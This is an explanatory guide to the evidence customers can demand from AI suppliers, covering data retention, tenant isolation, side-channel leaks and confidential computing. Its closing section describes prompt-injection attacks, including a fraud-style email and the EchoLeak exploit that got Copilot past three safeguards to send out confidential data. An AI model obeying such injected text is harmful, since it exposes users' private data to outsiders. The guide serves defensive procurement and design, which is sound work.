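# Security assurance for AI services: what customers should ask suppliers, and the standards behind the questions

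## AI services and the evidence a customer can ask for

Security assurance for AI services means checking whether a company that sells AI protects its customers as well as it claims to. An AI service is software that a supplier runs and a customer uses, in which an AI model produces outputs or takes actions. Examples include ChatGPT, the coding assistant in a programmer's editor, and the chatbot on an airline's website. The supplier is the company that sells the service to the customer, and often it did not build the model itself.

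Customers of an AI service give it documents, source code or personal records, and sometimes the power to send mail or run programs. They usually cannot inspect the machines that run the service, so they have to ask for evidence, which ranges from a line on a sales page to the results of an attack they mounted themselves.

### The path of one request

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, publishes a fairly detailed account of where its customers' data goes. When a programmer at a customer firm asks the editor's chat about a bug, the editor, running on the programmer's computer, collects recently viewed files, the conversation so far and code that looks relevant as context for the question. The customer has most of its control at this stage. It can list files that should not be sent (Cursor promises only its "best effort" on these), block particular models, and switch on Privacy Mode, which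 bars training on the customer's code.

Cursor's *Security*, a page on the company's site, described the next steps as of mid-2026. The request reaches a gateway, a program that routes incoming traffic. The gateway reads a Privacy Mode marker and uses it to send the request to one of two near-identical sets of servers. If the marker is missing, the gateway treats the request as if Privacy Mode were on. The chosen servers, mostly on Amazon's cloud, assemble the final prompt, the complete text that the model will receive, and send it to a company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

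The supplier controls everything between the user and the model developer, including some choices users might think they have made themselves. A programmer who picks an Anthropic model may still have text sent to OpenAI, for instance for a summary, unless the customer has blocked OpenAI's models. Paying the model developer directly does not change the route either. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that requests made with a customer's own access key still pass through Cursor's servers, because the final prompt is built there.

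The model developer controls the model's training, version and built-in safeguards. If it also runs the model, it controls what is kept after answering. Most models in Cursor run under zero data retention, which means the company running the model does not store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. The November 2026 version of Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* names three models outside that arrangement, all versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic stores their inputs and outputs for automatic and human reviews meant to prevent harm. For enterprise customers and anyone in Privacy Mode, requests to these models fail until an administrator accepts the terms.

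The last supplier is the cloud host, which controls the physical machines, the network and the separation between tenants. The host may have no connection to the model's developer. GitHub's Copilot assistant uses Claude models hosted by Amazon, Google and Anthropic itself. GitHub also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with publicly available weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It runs this model on American machines that it manages with Microsoft, and sends no customer prompts to Moonshot. The host can also depend on the customer's price plan. Copilot's inline suggestions come from Microsoft's Azure cloud for business customers and from Fireworks AI for free and student users.

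Each outside company that receives the customer's data from the supplier is a subprocessor. Cursor's mid-2026 list had 27 entries. Nine of them could see customers' code, one more stored it in obfuscated form, and two received search queries that might derive from it. Whether a model developer counts as a subprocessor depends on the contract. Zed, another maker of code editors, distinguishes two cases in its *Subprocessor List*. When a customer runs an outside AI agent through its own account with a model company, that company handles the data under its agreement with the customer. When the customer uses a model that Zed hosts, the model company is Zed's subprocessor, and the customer's only agreement is with Zed.

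### Who is responsible for what

Many companies can be involved in delivering an AI service, so each can blame another when something goes wrong. Microsoft divides the work into three layers. The platform layer runs the model. The application layer builds the prompt, pulls in company data and connects other programs. The usage layer covers who may log in, what they may enter and how they treat the answers. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

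The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, divides responsibility more finely in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. How these layers are divided between supplier and customer depends on what the customer bought.

With a chat subscription, the supplier runs all the technical layers, but the customer decides which staff may use the service, what data they may paste into it and how to configure it.

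A customer that reaches a model through a programming interface (API), which lets its own software send prompts and receive answers, takes on much more responsibility than the buyer of a finished product. It designs the application, writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and builds the checks on inputs and outputs. CoSAI makes this customer accountable for the standing instructions, but assigns that responsibility to the application's developer in a finished product. Under the definitions in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, such a customer is both a "developer" and a "system operator" and has the duties of each.

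CoSAI puts AI features added to existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Einstein, in the same class as ChatGPT, but they differ from a chat subscription in how they get data. The software may already hold the customer's mail or sales records, so nobody has to paste anything in. A model developer may begin to receive that data under a contract the customer signed before the feature existed. The customer needs to know what the feature can access and who can turn it on.

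In an example from CoSAI, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model developer is responsible for how vulnerable its model is to such tricks and for documenting the weakness. The cloud host is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and its own incident procedures.

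This map is useful, but it doesn't fully settle who is accountable. CoSAI says each activity should have exactly one accountable party, yet it marks four of the five layers "shared" for customers of finished AI applications. It also leaves liability and penalties to law and contracts. The law may not favour the customer. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its actual bereavement policy. The Australian government's buyer's guide, *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), tells buyers to ask who will be accountable once the system is live, and to record named contacts and the supplier's duties in writing.

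### What AI adds to ordinary software security

Passwords, encryption and quick repair of known flaws matter as much for an AI service as for any other software. AI services also have some new problems, and these change which answers a customer should accept.

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. A programmer can mark a field in a database query as data, and the database will then never run its contents as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such divide. The model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. If a recruiter's AI service scores job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may follow that instruction. This is prompt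 injection, an attack through text that the model reads. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as programmers fixed the equivalent attack on databases, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Model behaviour is statistical. A database access rule blocks a given request every time, but a model that refuses a malicious instruction once may follow it when it is repeated or reworded. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. A customer learns very little from a supplier's claim that it protects against prompt injection unless the supplier also gives this rate and describes the test.

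A supplier can replace the model behind a service without changing what the user sees. Sometimes the model changes within a single conversation. For example, when a request to Claude Fable triggers one of that model's security guardrails, Cursor automatically sends it to Claude Opus instead. ETSI requires operators to tell users before they update a model. It also recommends that developers offer versioned APIs, which let a customer's software keep calling a known version, and that they treat a major update as a new model and test it again. Because models change, evidence about a service can quickly become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

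Finally, deleting a customer's data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Cursor undertakes to delete a departing customer's data within 30 days, including backups. But if it has already trained models on that data, which it does only when Privacy Mode is off, it will not immediately retrain them. Customers should therefore settle permission to train before the first upload.

### Controls, assurance and the kinds of evidence

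A control is a specific safeguard, technical or organisational, meant to prevent or detect a harm. Assurance is evidence that gives a customer grounds to believe that controls exist and work. NIST, the American standards agency, lists several definitions of assurance, including "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds. The term can be confusing because "assurances" usually means promises in everyday English. The Australian guide uses the word that way when it tells buyers to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances".

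Cursor's two sets of servers show the difference between a control and assurance that it works. The separation is a control, and so is the rule that the private servers write no logs by default. Cursor's description is specific and the design seems sensible, but a customer has only Cursor's word that these controls work. An auditor who examined the logs would provide assurance, as would a tester who sent marked text through the private servers and looked for traces of it.

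The first difference between these kinds of evidence is who vouches for them. The table below lists them from least to most independent of the supplier.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sales claim | The supplier's marketing staff | It can show what the supplier is willing to promise in public. |
| Self-assessment | The supplier's own staff, with no outside auditor | It can show which controls the supplier believes it has, in enough detail to question. |
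| Audit report (SOC 2 is the usual example) | An independent auditor | It can show that stated controls passed the auditor's tests, and where they did not. |
| Certificate | A certifying body | It can show that an organisation or product met a named standard within a stated scope. |
| Outside technical test | Specialist testers | It can show whether skilled attackers got past particular controls at one moment. |
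| Customer's own test | The customer | It can show how the service behaves with the customer's own data, tools and permissions. |

Much of this ordering is older than generative AI. *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014), published by CESG, then the British government's information security authority, distinguished between a cloud supplier's own assertions, independent validation and independent testing. It treated a contractual commitment as a separate approach. A contract gives the customer a remedy if a control fails, but does not show that the control works.

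More independent evidence is not always stronger. A certified supplier has been assessed against a standard it did not write, but CESG cautioned that an organisation can hold a certificate whose scope misses the customer's concern, or one granted after an auditor confirmed only that a policy exists. A detailed self-assessment can be more informative than such a certificate. The customer's own test is the most independent evidence but also the shallowest, because the customer sees only the service's output and cannot tell whether a subprocessor kept a copy of the customer's data.

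Auditors are also limited in what they can verify. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

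Customers can learn little about a document's independence from its type. CoSAI's minimum list for a model developer includes documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, an inventory of software components and the results of attack exercises. The developer's own staff could have produced every item. For a cloud host, the list includes a SOC 2 report, a summary of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) and commitments on incident response. A supplier of finished AI applications should provide whichever of these apply to its product. Some of this evidence is provided in shortened form. Cursor, for example, offers its SOC 2 report on request, but only an executive summary of its latest penetration test.

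A customer needs evidence about the deployed configuration, which is the service as that customer runs it, with its particular model version, data connections, tools and permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part examined in isolation. A customer makes this error when it accepts a model developer's test results as proof about a service that connects the same model to its mailboxes. Before it can judge any supplier's answers about the deployed configuration, a customer has to decide which protections to require, find out which standards define them, and work out how to check what the supplier says.

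## Questions about customer data

If a lawyer uploads a draft contract to an AI service and asks for a summary, the supplier may keep the question, the file and the answer in different places for different lengths of time. The supplier can truthfully say "We don't train on your data" while keeping copies of the contract in a log, a backup and a search index. The Australian guide *Questions to ask AI suppliers* advises buyers to get retention and deletion terms in writing, along with a clear statement about training. Customers will learn more if they ask about each kind of copy separately.

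### Where the copies go

The machine running the model holds the contract in memory while the model answers. This copy is unavoidable, and it should disappear when the answer is finished.

As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for every token. Prompt caching keeps these numbers after the request ends, so that later requests with the same opening don't have to recompute them. OpenAI may hold them, encrypted, on storage attached to the processor for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory for the lifetime of the cache. Both companies allow this under zero data retention because the numbers aren't text. But they are derived from the text, so a strict customer should count them as a short-lived copy of it.

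If the lawyer wants to return to the conversation tomorrow, the supplier has to save it. OpenAI calls this kind of data application state. It keeps a file sent through its API until the customer deletes it or the file reaches a preset expiry date. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately in the user's library, so the lawyer could delete the conversation while the contract remains stored.

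Suppliers also keep logs to catch misuse. OpenAI's API logs can contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as possible fraud. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

A supplier's staff may read some of the customer data it keeps. For personal accounts, OpenAI's listed reasons include customer support, legal matters and improving its models (unless the user has opted out), and it logs all such access. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) uses its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* to ask its own suppliers whether employees can see prompts and responses and "under what circumstances". The circumstances matter more, since almost every supplier has some way for a person to see them.

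Deleted data can survive in backups. OpenAI's backups, for example, may keep a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. Customer data may also be used to train models, and deleting the data later does not undo that training.

| Copy | Question to ask | A sufficient answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live processing | Which companies' machines handle our text in readable form? | "Ours and one model host's. Here are their names and regions." | "All data is encrypted." |
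| Cache | What do you cache, for how long, and can another customer's request use it? | "Numbers computed from prompts, for up to 24 hours, separately for each customer." | "We don't store prompts." |
| Saved chats and files | Does deleting a chat also delete its files and search entries? | "Search entries go within a day. Users must delete files separately, here." | "Users can delete their data at any time." |
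| Misuse logs | Do the logs hold our text or only scores, and for how long? | "Text for 30 days, and flagged text for two years." | "We keep data only as long as necessary." |
| Human review | Who can read our text, what allows them to, and can we see the record? | "Twelve named reviewers, after an automatic flag. You can export the access log." | "Only authorised personnel have access." |
| Backups | How long after deletion does the last backup copy disappear? | "No more than 60 days." | "We follow industry best practice." |
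| Training | Will you or any subprocessor train any model on our prompts, files, outputs or feedback? | "No, and the contract says so." | "We never sell your data." |

The customer can't tell from the evasive answers whether a copy exists, even if they are all true. A sufficient answer can be unwelcome but still help the customer plan, as when a supplier admits to keeping flagged text for two years.

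### What zero data retention leaves out

Customers usually have to apply for zero data retention. OpenAI requires prior approval and also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of the misuse logs but lets features continue to store data. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a company with several accounts may have it on only some of them.

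Zero data retention (ZDR) has enough exceptions to change how much protection it gives, because many features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days, and code execution, which can keep it for 30. OpenAI's exclusions include uploaded files, stored conversations, fine-tuning and searchable document stores. Anthropic does not block the excluded features for customers with ZDR, but treats each use as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement". A programmer who adds file storage to an application can therefore make that choice for the whole company, perhaps without knowing it. Blocking is clearly possible, since Anthropic's API rejects most ineligible requests with an error for customers with health data under a different arrangement. Customers with ZDR should build a similar block into their own software.

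The arrangement also covers fewer products than its name suggests. Anthropic's version excludes the ordinary chat interface of its Team and Enterprise plans and the web console where developers test prompts. When the model calls outside tools, those tools keep data under their own terms.

Suppliers make further exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Even with zero retention in place, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session, and it keeps the classifiers' results in any case. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review and reporting.

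Since June 2026, retention has also depended on the choice of model. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. These include the Claude Fable models that Cursor lists as exceptions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the retained text. If a classifier flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

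This was a real loss for banks and hospitals, and both companies have since designed systems to address it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The customer keeps its prompts and outputs on storage it controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only a category and a severity, while the customer receives the full alert. Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said that flags would go directly to the customer's staff and that no Anthropic employee would need to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then,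 according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications, on terms that Anthropic can change or withdraw.

Both designs seem better than 30 days of storage at the supplier, but in both the supplier's monitoring software still has to read the text. A customer should ask where that software runs and exactly what it sends back. OpenAI's promise is also less firm than its announcement suggests. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it.

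### Business and personal accounts compared

Under their published terms in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each treat the same text very differently depending on which account sent it.

| | OpenAI, business | OpenAI, personal | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Off unless the customer opts in | On unless the user opts out | Only with the customer's permission | Only if the user's setting allows it |
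| Normal storage | API logs for up to 30 days; chats until someone deletes them | Chats until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days | API data for up to 30 days; chats until someone deletes them | Chats until the user deletes them; up to 5 years in training systems if the user allows training |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions |
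| Flagged content | Longer where needed to prevent harm | Longer where security or law requires | Text for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 | Text for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 |

OpenAI saves business chats indefinitely by default. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can instead set a retention period of 90 days or more.

Opting out of training on a personal account does not rule out all training on the user's data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, the entire conversation may be used for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the programming environment around a task, and the main opt-out does not change it. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cyber defence,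 OpenAI may use content to improve its models whatever the user's setting.

Personal users who have let Anthropic train on their chats can later opt out. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* that it will then use neither old nor new chats in future training, but chats already included in current training runs or finished models will remain there. Anthropic also treats feedback separately, keeping the data associated with it for five years on both business and personal accounts.

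For its API, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete data within 30 days by default, but its developer documentation states that conversation content "is not retained by default" except for Covered Models. It is safer to assume that content is kept for up to 30 days. A customer that depends on content not being retained should have that written into the contract.

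For many organisations, the personal columns matter more than the business ones. An employee who pastes the contract into a private account sends it under consumer terms, even if the employer has negotiated different ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, follows the terms of the account used to access it, so two colleagues may be using it under different terms. A customer should ask how it can stop staff from signing in with the wrong account.

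### When a court overrode a deletion promise

Retention promises nearly always contain an exception for legal duties, and that exception can be broad. In May 2025, while the New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts. The plaintiffs thought the logs might contain evidence. Days later the court refused to narrow the order.

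According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI had to keep even the chats they had deleted. It stored this material separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to see it.

The judge clarified in a hearing on 27 May that the preservation order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Zero-retention customers were safer still, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. The order did cover users of the Team plan, although it was also a paid product for businesses.

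OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York made this official on 9 October by approving an agreement between the two sides in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Some of the data already saved remained. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, quoted two exceptions: the existing logs would stay accessible, and OpenAI had to keep data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged. OpenAI said it would still hold limited data from April to September 2025, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

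In November 2025 the judge in the lawsuit ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). An order for 88 million more output logs followed in March 2026. By July the publishers were asking for sanctions and accusing OpenAI of deleting logs, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

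OpenAI fought the original order and did not break its 30-day deletion promise, which had always included a legal exception. Customers were reliably protected only if the text did not exist. Customers should ask whether a supplier will notify them of a legal demand and contest it, but for the most sensitive material it is safer to make sure that nobody stores it.

### Keeping customers apart on shared systems

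Most AI suppliers serve many customers, called tenants, from the same machines. A model does not learn from a prompt by answering it, so if one customer sees another's text, the cause is usually the software around the model, unless the supplier has trained on that text.

ChatGPT had such a failure in March 2023, caused by a bug in a caching library rather than by the model. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

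Search indexes built from company documents need particular care. To let a model answer questions about a firm's contracts, the supplier splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the service converts the question into an embedding too, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it and adds them to the model's prompt.

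A supplier can give each customer a separate index, or put everyone in one index and attach a customer label to each passage. The shared index is cheaper, but its safety depends on every search filtering by the right label. One forgotten filter can expose every customer's documents. A failure does less damage when each customer has a separate index and a separate key.

Searches of the index must also follow the customer's internal access permissions. If the supplier copied each document's permissions when it built the index, an employee who has since lost access to a document may still get answers from it. The customer should ask whether the service checks permissions at each search and before passages reach the model. Instructing the model to keep a passage secret is no substitute, partly because prompt injection can override the instruction.

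Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, although some suppliers imply that they are anonymous. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a system that recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings alone. An embedding index should therefore have the same protection as the documents, and deleting a document should include deleting its embeddings.

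### Two leaks through timing and size

A supplier can keep each customer's text separate and still leak information about it, for example through a shared prompt cache. The model starts answering sooner when the opening of a prompt is already cached. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt, time the reply and learn whether somebody else recently sent the same opening.

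Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested for such sharing in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They measured how long each service took to return its first token. In some trials, one account sent a long random prompt, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same beginning. In the others, the prompt was entirely new. If the two sets of times differed by more than chance could explain, the accounts were sharing a cache. The team detected caching at eight of 17 API providers, and seven of those shared the cache among all users. OpenAI was one of the seven, with a shared cache detected in an embedding model.

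The team told the providers in October 2024, before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching policy. The attack is limited because the attacker has to guess the start of a prompt word for word. It is most worrying where prompts follow a known template and only a name or a number is secret. Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers with only a modest loss of speed, so suppliers have little excuse for still sharing one.

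The other leak occurs even when traffic is encrypted. Chat services stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to pick out questions about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and timings alone. They used 100 versions of a question on that topic, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions.

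The researchers tested 28 models. For many of them, the classifier scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines how many targets it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The researchers also estimated a harder case, with one conversation on the target topic among 10,000 others. For many models, the classifier could still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An internet provider or a government could use such a tool to pick out people to investigate. The tool would not let them read the messages, and they would have to train a classifier on each topic in advance.

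OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure responded by adding random text of varying length to each streamed chunk. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also deployed protections. Microsoft judged that Azure's change brought the attack below the level of a practical risk. But in the paper's tests, padding, grouping tokens together and injecting fake packets each weakened the attack without stopping it completely. A customer with very sensitive topics can ask whether the supplier pads its streams, or turn streaming off and receive each answer in one piece.

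### Encryption and who holds the keys

Suppliers often answer questions about data by saying it is encrypted. OpenAI, for example, encrypts business data with AES-256 at rest (on disk) and with TLS 1.2 or later in transit (over the network). These are sound and ordinary choices. Encryption in transit prevents someone on the network from reading the contract, and encryption at rest does the same for someone who steals a disk. Neither prevents access by the supplier's own software, which has the keys, or by an employee or intruder who can issue commands to that software.

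Customer-held keys give customers some control over the supplier's access to their stored data. The supplier encrypts the data with a working key, then encrypts that key with a second key kept in the customer's key-management system. Each time the supplier needs the data, it must send a request to that system to decrypt the working key. The customer can log these requests or refuse them, and refusal leaves the stored data unreadable. Anthropic offers this option to eligible organisations for data from Covered Models.

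Revoking a key does not undo anything the supplier has already read, and it does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it. A language model calculates with numbers that represent words, and ordinary encryption scrambles the patterns that the calculation depends on. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it is normally far too slow for large models, so some part of the supplier's system must have access to the plain text.

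OpenAI plans to store content under customers' keys. Its staff would have no copy of the keys, but its automated monitoring would still need the decrypted text. Customers should ask which programs may use their keys and for what purpose.

### Confidential computing and hardware attestation

Confidential computing is designed to protect data while it is being processed, when it has to be readable. The processor encrypts a reserved area of memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and by the cloud host's administrators. Hardware attestation is the processor's signed proof of which software is running in that area. It is unrelated to an auditor's attestation.

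For the lawyer's contract, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one line of the program changes the fingerprint.
3. The customer's software sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report with that number, the fingerprint and a public key that belongs to the protected program.
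4. The customer's software checks the signature, the number (so that nobody can replay an old report) and the fingerprint.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the contract with the public key. Only the protected program can decrypt it.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so those processors need protection too. Nvidia has offered it since its H100 generation, and those chips produce their own reports. The customer's software should check both reports.

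A valid report proves that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not that the program is safe. A program that saved every prompt would get an equally valid report, so the fingerprint is useful only if somebody has inspected the software it identifies. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for inspection and lists the fingerprints in a public log, and the phone will not send data to a server whose fingerprint is not in the log.

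The report also covers only one machine. If the prompt first passes through the supplier's ordinary servers, as it does at Cursor, those servers can read all of it, however well the model's host is protected. A supplier that advertises confidential computing should be able to say where on the route data is in plain text outside that protection.

Attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat the hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), academic researchers placed a home-made probe costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled output. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret signing keys from Intel machines that passed every official check. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation reports for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used the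 technique to undermine Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks of this kind among the threats their products defend against.

That exclusion is awkward because customers adopt confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the host, and the host has physical access to the servers. The technology still keeps out curious administrators and intruders who have taken over the operating system remotely, which are more common dangers than a probe soldered into a server. But customers still need evidence about who can enter the data centre and handle the machines. An attested server that streams its answers can also leak their topics through packet sizes, as any other streaming server can.

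## Questions about prompt injection and AI agents

Encryption and separate indexes keep outsiders away from a customer's data, but the AI service itself has permission to read it. An attacker may be able to make the service disclose that data, usually through prompt injection. The possible harm is greater when the service is an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email or running code.

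### Why a model obeys text from strangers

A language model has no built-in divide between instructions and data, so a sentence in an email can have the same effect on it as a sentence in the user's request. The supplier's software can label where each email starts and ends, but the model processes those labels as tokens, like the rest of the text. Training makes a model more likely to follow some parts of a prompt than others, but it does not create a firm divide.

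Early attacks were blunt commands, which newer models often ignore. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email from 2025, which worked half the time in testing, looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system" and said the assistant had full authorisation to send them.

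David C compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into misusing them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

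A customer should therefore ask what an attacker could do if the model obeyed every injected instruction. A supplier that replies only that it blocks prompt injection has not answered this question. According to David C, the attacker could at worst do whatever direct access to the model's tools would allow.

### How EchoLeak exposed data in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

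*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email carried instructions written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could bring the email into the prompt alongside internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put confidential details into its answer, in a form that made the employee's program send them to an outside address without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier to spot injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of websites that the program was allowed to contact.

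Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, customers did not need to act, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

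Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside text. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. Excluding those messages restores a boundary between strangers and internal files, but Copilot may then miss something useful that a client wrote.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the entry for EchoLeak in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists Copilot as a service that runs only on the supplier's machines. The repair took about four months. Customers had no update to install and no version number to check, so they had to rely on Microsoft's word that the flaw was fixed. A customer can ask any supplier which injection flaws outsiders have reported in the past year, how long each repair took and when customers heard about it.

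### Three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak worked because Copilot could read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that any agent with all three abilities is open to this kind of theft. Many suppliers have fixed individual products, usually by stopping them from sending data out. But a customer that connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination even if none of those suppliers made a mistake.

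Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule that an agent working without supervision should meet at most two of the three conditions in one session. Meta widens the last condition from sending data to also include changing things, because an attacker who cannot steal a file may still be able to delete it. The table applies the rule to an agent that manages email.

| Condition removed | How the agent changes | What the customer loses | What can still go wrong |
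|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads mail only from approved senders. | Help with mail from strangers | An attacker takes over an approved sender's account. |
| Private data | It works in a test mailbox with nothing sensitive in it. | Most of the agent's purpose | An attacker uses it to send spam. |
| A way out | It writes only to approved recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | Quick replies to new contacts | An attacker distorts a summary, or a person approves a bad draft without reading it. |

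The conditions an agent works under can also change partway through a task. It could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability afterwards, because text from the web is still in the prompt.

The route for sending data out is generally the easiest condition to remove, according to Willison's weblog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. OpenAI offers an optional ChatGPT setting that does this. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, web browsing then uses only stored copies of pages, agent mode and deep research stop working, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. These restrictions don't depend on the model recognising an attack. However, an injected instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and the setting doesn't change network access in Codex. In workplaces that manage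 their own accounts, it also doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe.

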